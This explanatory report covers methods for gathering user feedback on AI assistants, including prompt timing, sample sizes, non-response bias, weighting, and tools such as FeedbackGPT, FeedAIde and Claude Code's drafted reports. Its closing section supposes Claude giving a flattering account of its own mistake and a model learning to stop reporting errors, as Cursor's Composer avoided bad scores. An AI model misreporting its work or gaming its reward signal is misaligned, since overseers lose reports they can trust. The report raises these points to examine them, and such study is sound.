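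Two recent studies of AI programming assistants also suggest that timing affects how people respond to interruptions, though the assistants were offering help, not asking for ratings. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues followed 15 professional developers for five days. The developers engaged with 52% of the offers made just after they had committed changes (saved a finished set of edits). They dismissed 62% of the offers made after they had rejected one of the AI's edits. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because the assistant offered a review after a commit but more help with the edit after a rejection.

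In *Assistance or Disruption* (2025), programmers engaged with 53% of 398 unprompted messages from an AI assistant, ignored or missed 35%, and found 12% disruptive. Messages generally worked best at the boundaries between tasks, except at the end of a block of code. Programmers finished blocks so often that the assistant sent too many messages, and they ignored about half of these messages. An assistant that times its messages well therefore still needs a limit on how often it sends them.

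Users often start reading a chat answer when it ends, so that may be a poor time to ask for feedback. A better moment might be when the user copies the answer or opens a new conversation. But a company that asked only after people copied an answer would rarely hear from those who found nothing worth copying.

### More prompts or longer questionnaires

Psychologists have tested frequency in experience-sampling studies, which send people questionnaires on their phones several times a day about their current moods and activities. In *The effects of sampling frequency and questionnaire length on perceived burden, compliance*, Eisele, Vachon and colleagues randomly assigned 163 students to receive three, six or nine questionnaires a day for two weeks, each with 30 or 60 questions. In *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance*, Hasselhorn, Ottenstein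 and Lischetzke (2021) tested frequency on 313 students for a week and questionnaire length on another 282 for two weeks.

| Trial | What changed | Burden on a seven-point scale | Questionnaires completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisele and colleagues | From 3 to 6 or 9 a day | No significant change | No significant change |
| Eisele and colleagues | From 30 to 60 questions | Rose by 0.62 | Fell, e.g. from 89% to 84% |
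| Hasselhorn and colleagues | From 3 to 9 a day | Rose from 2.01 to 2.56 | 71% and 68%, not a significant difference |
| Hasselhorn and colleagues | From 33 to 82 questions | 2.40 and 2.51, not a significant difference | 75% and 72%, not a significant difference |

The two teams disagree about what people find burdensome. Differences in pay may explain why they disagree about frequency. Eisele and colleagues paid students 40 euros for three questionnaires a day and 80 for nine, which may have made up for the extra trouble, while Hasselhorn and colleagues offered both groups the same amount. The disagreement about length may come from how long students had to respond. Those in Eisele's trial had 90 seconds to start a questionnaire, while those in Hasselhorn's had 45 minutes and could wait for a convenient moment.

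Across the trials, students who received more questionnaires a day completed about the same share of them, but they may have answered less carefully. Eisele and colleagues found no sign of this when they asked students how attentive they had been and included a few test questions. Ulitzsch, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effect of experience sampling study design on careless and insufficient*, reanalysed the same data using the time students spent on each screen. They found that more questionnaires a day led to more careless answers and made carelessness rise faster over the two weeks. Longer questionnaires had no such effect. If this is right, a company that monitored only its response rate could miss a decline in answer quality.

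Another study, *Investigating dynamics in attentive and inattentive responding together with their contextual correlates*, found that people who felt burdened by the number of questionnaires were more likely to remain careless once they had started. After answering one questionnaire carelessly, they had a 91% chance of doing the same on the next, compared with 63% for others. However, they were also less likely to become careless in the first place (1% against 4%). If those chances stayed constant, their careless spells would last about 11 questionnaires instead of three, but both groups would answer roughly a tenth of their questionnaires carelessly.

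Students in these trials had agreed to take part, received money or vouchers, and knew when the study would end. Chat users have none of these reasons to keep answering, so their response rate may fall faster as questions become more frequent. But nine 30-question questionnaires a day come to 270 questions, far more than any chat product asks. For chat companies, the disagreement over length matters most for comparison prompts, because they require reading.

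### The missing experiment in chat

Since 2025, no company or research group appears to have published an experiment that randomly varied how often a chat product asks for feedback. In their October 2026 study, Frik and colleagues say there is little user research on feedback tools for generative AI. They name one notable exception, Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey of ChatGPT users, but it didn't vary how often users were asked for feedback. Companies may have run such experiments and kept the results private.

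A chat company could randomly assign users to see a question daily, weekly, monthly or never. It could then compare how many answered, how quickly they clicked, how many turned the questions off and how many were still using the product a month later. Each user would have to stay in the same group across sessions, because annoyance builds up from one session to the next. Anthropic already has much of what it would need to run this experiment, since it can change Claude Code's default sampling rate remotely.

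The experiment would need about 52,500 users in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall in monthly retention from 50% to 49%. HabitLab averaged fewer than 300 per group, enough to detect only large effects. A one-point loss would still matter to a product with hundreds of millions of users.

### How many answers are enough

Even without such an experiment, a company can avoid asking more people than it needs to. If p is the share of satisfied users, the number of answers needed for a given margin of error at 95% confidence is

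answers needed = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

The term p(1 − p) is largest when half of users are satisfied, so an estimate within one percentage point needs at most 0.9604 / 0.0001, or about 9,600 answers. At a response rate of 10%, that takes about 96,000 prompts. A product with ten million sessions a day could show that many by asking in less than 1% of one day's sessions. If 85% of users are satisfied, about 4,900 answers are enough.

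When few people respond, a product has to show many more prompts to get enough answers. In one LinkedIn study, about 0.6% of members responded to a survey in the app. At that rate, getting 9,600 answers would take 1.6 million prompts, or 16% of the day's sessions. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many answers, and a company that wants the same precision for each of 20 languages needs 20 times as many as it would for a single overall estimate.

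### What the other 90% might think

Random sampling doesn't remove non-response bias, but a company can calculate how large the error could be. Suppose 10% of the people who see a question answer it, and 85% of those who answer are satisfied. Satisfied respondents are then 8.5% of everyone who saw the question. True satisfaction could be anywhere from 8.5%, if none of the people who didn't answer are satisfied, to 98.5%, if all of them are.

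The width of this range equals the share of people who didn't answer, so collecting more answers at the same response rate wouldn't narrow it. If half of people answered, true satisfaction would lie between 42.5% and 92.5%.

These limits are based on the worst case for people who didn't answer. A company can get a narrower range by assuming more about them, but it has to base that assumption on something other than the survey. For example, if satisfaction among non-respondents is within ten points of that among respondents, true satisfaction lies between 76% and 94%.

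Duan and colleagues give a formula for non-response bias that can be written as

error in the survey result = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

If 85% of respondents and 75% of non-respondents are satisfied, a survey with a 10% response rate would report 85% satisfaction when the true figure is 76%. The margin of error from the 9,600 answers would be less than one point, but it wouldn't account for this nine-point error.

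LinkedIn members who responded differed from those who didn't. People actively looking for a job were six times as likely to answer as those who weren't (0.96% against 0.16%). Their net promoter score for LinkedIn was also 22 points higher. This score is the percentage of people who rate their willingness to recommend a product at 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the percentage who rate it from 0 to 6. Response patterns can also change when the product does, since people who dislike a redesign may be especially keen to say so.

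People who complete a survey sometimes differ from those who don't in their habits but not noticeably in their opinions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed people who use AI chat assistants and found that 81% of those who finished the survey used the assistants daily, compared with 29% of those who stopped partway. The two groups' satisfaction with ChatGPT didn't differ significantly, but only 20 of the people who stopped partway had rated it. The survey also has no answers from people who never started it.

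### Weighting the answers

A company can correct for some non-response bias by giving more weight to answers from people who were less likely to respond. In inverse-probability weighting, each answer's weight is one divided by the probability of obtaining it. This probability is the chance that the person sees the question multiplied by the chance that they then answer it. The company sets the first chance but has to estimate the second from what it knows about its users.

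In this invented example, a company shows 96,000 prompts to users with equal chances of seeing them, so the weights only have to correct for who answers:

| Users | Prompts | Response rate | Answers | Satisfied respondents | Weight per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 19,200 | 30% | 5,760 | 91% | 3.3 |
| Occasional | 76,800 | 5% | 3,840 | 76% | 20 |

Without weights, 85% of the answers are positive, because daily users supply 60% of the answers even though they received only 20% of the prompts. Weighting each group by its share of the prompts lowers estimated satisfaction to 79%. It also increases the margin of error from about 0.7 to 1.1 points, because the estimate now depends more on the smaller set of answers from occasional users.

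For the weighted result to be right, three things have to be true:

- Within each group, people who answer are as satisfied on average as people who don't.
- Every kind of user has some chance of seeing the question and answering it. No weight can bring back a company that has turned the survey off for all its staff.
- The estimated response rates are accurate.

The company can't check the first condition from the ratings. Suppose satisfied occasional users are twice as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones (6.2% against 3.1%). The table would look the same, but only about 61% of occasional users would be satisfied, and overall satisfaction would be 67% instead of 79%. Dividing users into more groups helps only if the new groups explain why people answer.

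LinkedIn used a simple version of this method when it compared an old app with its replacement. It grouped members by whether they were looking for a job and how active they were on LinkedIn, then weighted each group to match its share of the app's users. In the examples Duan and colleagues report, the weighting lowered the net promoter score by 6.5 points in the United States, 10.9 in Germany and 0.6 in India. A more complex statistical model gave similar results, but this is only weak support because the model relied mostly on the same two facts about members.

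Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much bias remained, and that measuring it would usually require reaching non-respondents some other way. A company could do this cheaply with a small follow-up. In the example with a 10% response rate, it could offer 1,000 randomly chosen non-respondents a reward for answering. If 60% replied, the share of users whose opinion was unknown would fall from 90% to 36%. The range of possible satisfaction would shrink by the same amount, apart from a few points of sampling error, if the reward didn't change people's answers.

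## Asking for the reason behind a rating: FeedbackGPT and drafted reports

A company can't learn what to fix from ratings alone, however carefully it samples and weights them. A user may give an answer a thumbs down because it is false, too long, rude or about the wrong country's tax law. To find out which, the company has to ask another question, and a user who clicked a rating may not be willing to type a reason.

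### The form behind the thumb

Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, an Amazon Web Services guide for designers, describes the usual second step. Clicking thumbs down opens a small box with a list of possible reasons and an optional text field. The user can fill in the box or dismiss it. Cloudscape advises against asking many questions, because people abandon long forms.

Small details of the form affect what the company learns. When Frik and colleagues tested a form with eight preset reasons, most of the 13 users appreciated the list, but most also doubted or didn't realise that they could choose more than one. Users might therefore report an answer that was both wrong and offensive only as wrong. Some existing products don't list harm or bias as reasons. The tested form's text box was labelled "Do you have any other feedback?", which made some users think it was only for problems missing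 from the list, so they might not explain the one they had ticked.

Companies don't appear to publish how many people complete these forms. The nearest figure for ChatGPT comes from Cooper and Zafiroglu, who found that 152 of the 400 people who had used the thumbs (38%) had ever added a comment. The share of clicks that lead to a comment is probably much lower, because the 38% includes people who clicked many times but commented only once. People who had used other AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to comment, so the comments over-represent them.

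Choosing a reason from a menu may put off fewer people. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a Meta chatbot that showed a menu of reasons after each thumbs down. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), a later Meta study, users disliked about 2.2% of the chatbot's messages, and the reasons they chose account for nearly all of those dislikes. But if the site recorded a dislike only after the user chose a reason, it would have missed anyone who gave up at the menu. The reasons were also vague. Almost half of the dislikes were marked "nonsensical", and an engineer couldn't tell from that label what to change.

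Comments are scarce because users drop out at each step. Users of Google's coding assistant rated 0.6% of turns, or 6,000 per million. If half of those ratings were thumbs down and 10% of the thumbs down came with a comment, Google would get 300 explanations per million turns.

A company can also have a language model guess the reason. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) does this for 283 downvoted comments that an AI reviewer had made on research papers. This takes none of the users' time, but the guesses are based only on the text. In the study of Tencent's chatbot, outsiders often misjudged whether users had liked an answer, and guessing why is presumably harder.

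### Four barriers to useful criticism

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, studied why people's criticism of chatbots is often vague. They looked at feedback that users give the assistant during a conversation to get a better answer, not at reports to the company. Their users therefore had more to gain from giving feedback than someone filling in a form after a thumbs down.

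The researchers, from Johns Hopkins University and Adobe, first interviewed 16 people for half an hour each. Eleven had used chatbots for complex work such as coding or research, and the barriers come mainly from their interviews. The other five, who included teachers and retired people, mostly used chatbots for simpler questions. Several of them hadn't known they could correct an answer.

The first author then checked each sentence of the interviews against the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims of cooperative conversation: be relevant, be truthful, be clear, and give the right amount of information. He marked where the chatbot had broken a maxim and where the user had. Each maxim led to one barrier, so the number of barriers comes from Grice's list rather than from the interviews.

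FeedbackGPT, the researchers' prototype, looks like ChatGPT and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model, but adds seven features to address these barriers:

| Barrier | What the chatbot does | What the user does | What FeedbackGPT adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Loses track of the goal | Starts a new chat or gives up | Comments attached to highlighted passages; undo and redo |
| Verifiability | Makes things up | Skims instead of checking | An explanation of how the model used the feedback; two versions side by side |
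| Communication | Doesn't ask what an unclear request means | Can't put the problem into words | A "Feedback Huddle", where the model asks short questions; advice on a message before the user sends it |
| Informativeness | Does too much or too little | Just asks it to try again | Saved instructions, such as changing only the highlighted parts |

The huddle and the advice are also meant to help users give enough information. The explanation feature is the most doubtful. The researchers argue that an explanation written after the answer is more likely to be faithful to it. But a model can give a plausible but wrong account of its reasons, and they didn't test how accurate these explanations were.

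### Better comments, more work

To test the prototype, the researchers recruited 20 people through large technology companies and universities. Each did one writing task with ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT, in random order, and spent at least 20 minutes on each. The tasks, such as a fellowship application, drew on participants' own experience, so the model needed their input. The researchers counted any later message that judged, corrected or guided the assistant as feedback, and coded the quality of that feedback by hand.

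| Average per participant | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback that specified what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Feedback that was clear | 78% | 85% (not a significant difference) |
| Characters per feedback message | 242 | 585 |
| Satisfaction with the finished text (1–5) | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Perceived productivity (1–5) | 3.63 | 3.65 |

With FeedbackGPT, feedback became more specific and more closely tied to the goal, but not reliably clearer. Participants felt that the tool had helped them express themselves, yet they still sent unclear messages like "Need one more version". A company that only asked users whether such a tool helped would have missed these unclear messages.

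Participants' messages also became more than twice as long. At 200 characters a minute, typing all of the extra text would have added about 100 seconds to each message. However, FeedbackGPT added highlighted passages to the user's message, so the model may have written some of that text. Nine of the 20 participants still felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was on them.

This extra work didn't make participants noticeably happier with the finished text. Nobody else judged the texts, so they may have improved without participants noticing. A study of 20 people could also easily miss a small improvement.

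The experiment was also a weak test of three of the four barriers because they rarely came up. Loss of context was the most common complaint in the interviews, but in the experiment the model strayed from the goal in only 1.5% of turns with ChatGPT and 3.5% with FeedbackGPT. Communication and informativeness failures were also rare, while about half of all turns had verifiability problems. Because participants had all seven features at once, the results can't show which ones helped.

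### What volunteers can't show

Everyone in the experiment had agreed to spend an hour on it and had to finish both tasks, so the experiment shows what people's feedback is like when they give it, but not how many would give any in a live product. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the demanding tasks may have selected unusual participants, and that people's habits may change as they get used to the tool.

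A tool can improve the average comment and still leave a company with fewer good ones. Suppose users write 1,000 comments without the tool, and 320 of them (32%) refer to the user's goal. With the tool, 58% do, but the extra effort halves the number of comments to 500, so only 290 refer to the goal. A live test should give the tool to a random half of users and count useful comments per 1,000 turns, including turns where nobody commented.

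### FeedAIde's two questions

Asking users for details after they have submitted feedback often fails. *FeedAIde* (Ebrahimi Pourasad, Saghiri and Maalej, 2026) cites research showing that about 45% of developers' replies to app-store reviews ask for more information, and that many users never answer. The paper's tool for iPhone apps prompts for details while the user is still reporting the problem.

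When a user shakes the phone, FeedAIde sends a language model a screenshot, device details and a log of recent actions. The model suggests up to three things the user may want to report. The user picks one or writes their own, then answers two follow-up questions from the model, each with suggested answers. In the paper's example, a language-learning app has reset a user's daily streak. The log shows activity in different time zones, so FeedAIde asks about recent travel.

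The researchers tested FeedAIde with only seven gym employees, all users of the gym's internal app. Each reported the same two bugs and two feature requests with both FeedAIde and the app's ordinary text box, producing 54 usable reports. On a four-point scale, the participants rated FeedAIde easier to use (3.71 against 2.86) and much more helpful (3.43 against 1.14). Two experts, one of them an author of the paper, found the FeedAIde reports more complete.

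Much of the improvement came from data the app collected automatically, not from the questions. The score for steps needed to reproduce a bug rose from 0.14 to the maximum of 2, because FeedAIde attached the log of the user's actions. The app's version number appeared in every FeedAIde report and in none of the others. A developer could add the log and the version number to an ordinary form without asking users more questions.

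The questions were more useful for feature requests. Seven of the 13 requests made with FeedAIde explained the problem behind the request, compared with none of those in the text box. But the experts found that the questions often focused on refining the user's proposed solution rather than on why the user needed it. A chatbot could make the same mistake by asking how much shorter an answer should be when the user had trouble finding the one relevant paragraph.

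FeedAIde's first suggestions matched what people wanted to report only about 30% of the time. Each report needed four requests to the model, and each request took 10 to 20 seconds, so waiting could add 40 to 80 seconds. All seven participants wanted it to be faster. The researchers also gave participants the problems to report. About 20 people used the app at work and had submitted only two reports in over a year, so whether FeedAIde would lead to more reports is at least as important as whether it improves them.

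FeedAIde sends the finished report without first showing the user the model's summary, so the user can't correct it.

### When Claude drafts the report

Claude Code lets users check the report first. The unofficial release notes *Claude Code 2.1.212* (Tech Dev Notes, 2026) date the first version of this feature to 16 July 2026. Anthropic's documentation now lists version 2.1.238 as the minimum, which came out in the week of 17 August, according to *Week 34 · August 17–21, 2026* (Anthropic, 2026).

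Claude drafts a report when a tool keeps failing, when Claude can't help with a request, when the user points out a mistake or Claude detects one, or when the user asks for a report. Claude Code saves the draft on the user's computer and shows a card with its title. Pressing 1 opens the draft, pressing 2 twice sends it as written, and pressing 0 dismisses the card but keeps the draft. Users who open the draft can edit, send or discard it, or leave it for later. Unsent drafts normally expire after 30 days.

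By default, users see at most three cards per session. A programmer who runs ten sessions a day could still see up to 30, if Claude finds enough to report. After a user dismisses a card, Claude Code asks whether to turn the feature off, and it stops asking after they say no twice. Users can also choose a quiet mode that shows only the number of waiting drafts.

A report sent from the card never includes the conversation. But when a user opens the draft, "Send transcript" defaults to "yes" if the transcript is still available. Someone who opens a draft to check it for confidential details could therefore send Anthropic the whole conversation by overlooking one setting. Anthropic keeps transcripts shared this way for five years, compared with six months for those shared through the session survey.

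### From writing to checking

When the model drafts the report, the user has much less work to do. Typing a 600-character report at 200 characters a minute takes three minutes, while reading one takes about 25 seconds and sending it unread takes two keystrokes. People who would never fill in a form may therefore send a report, and it may include technical details they wouldn't have known to mention.

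But the card shows only the title, so Anthropic can receive a report that nobody has read. The user's approval then shows only that they were willing to send it, not that they agree with it. To tell the difference, Anthropic would need to know whether the user had opened or edited the draft.

Claude may also describe its own mistake too kindly. If it deletes a file the user wanted to keep, its draft might attribute the deletion to an unclear instruction, while the user would have written that Claude should have asked first. A user in a hurry may correct a wrong file name but leave that explanation unchanged. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.223* (2026), drafts now list what happened separately from what the user said. This should make such differences easier to see, though Claude still chooses what goes under each heading.

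Mistakes that Claude doesn't detect are a bigger problem, because Claude drafts no report unless the user points them out or asks for one. The release notes list overconfidence among the faults Claude can tag, but a model is unlikely to report an answer it is overconfident about.

The number of drafts is therefore a poor measure of quality. Suppose one version of Claude makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 sessions and drafts reports on 30% of them, while the next makes 60 and drafts reports on 70%. Drafts would rise from 30 to 42 even though mistakes fell by 40%. Training a model to draft fewer reports would be risky for the same reason, since it could learn to stop reporting its mistakes, much as Cursor's Composer learned to avoid bad scores.

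Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many drafts people send, edit or discard, or how accurate the drafts are. To check accuracy, it could take sessions in which users wrote their own reports and shared the transcript, and have Claude draft a report from each transcript without seeing the user's version. Staff would then compare the two. Anthropic could also ask users for one sentence about what went wrong before showing them Claude's draft. This would take a few more seconds but would record the user's view before Claude's wording could influence it.
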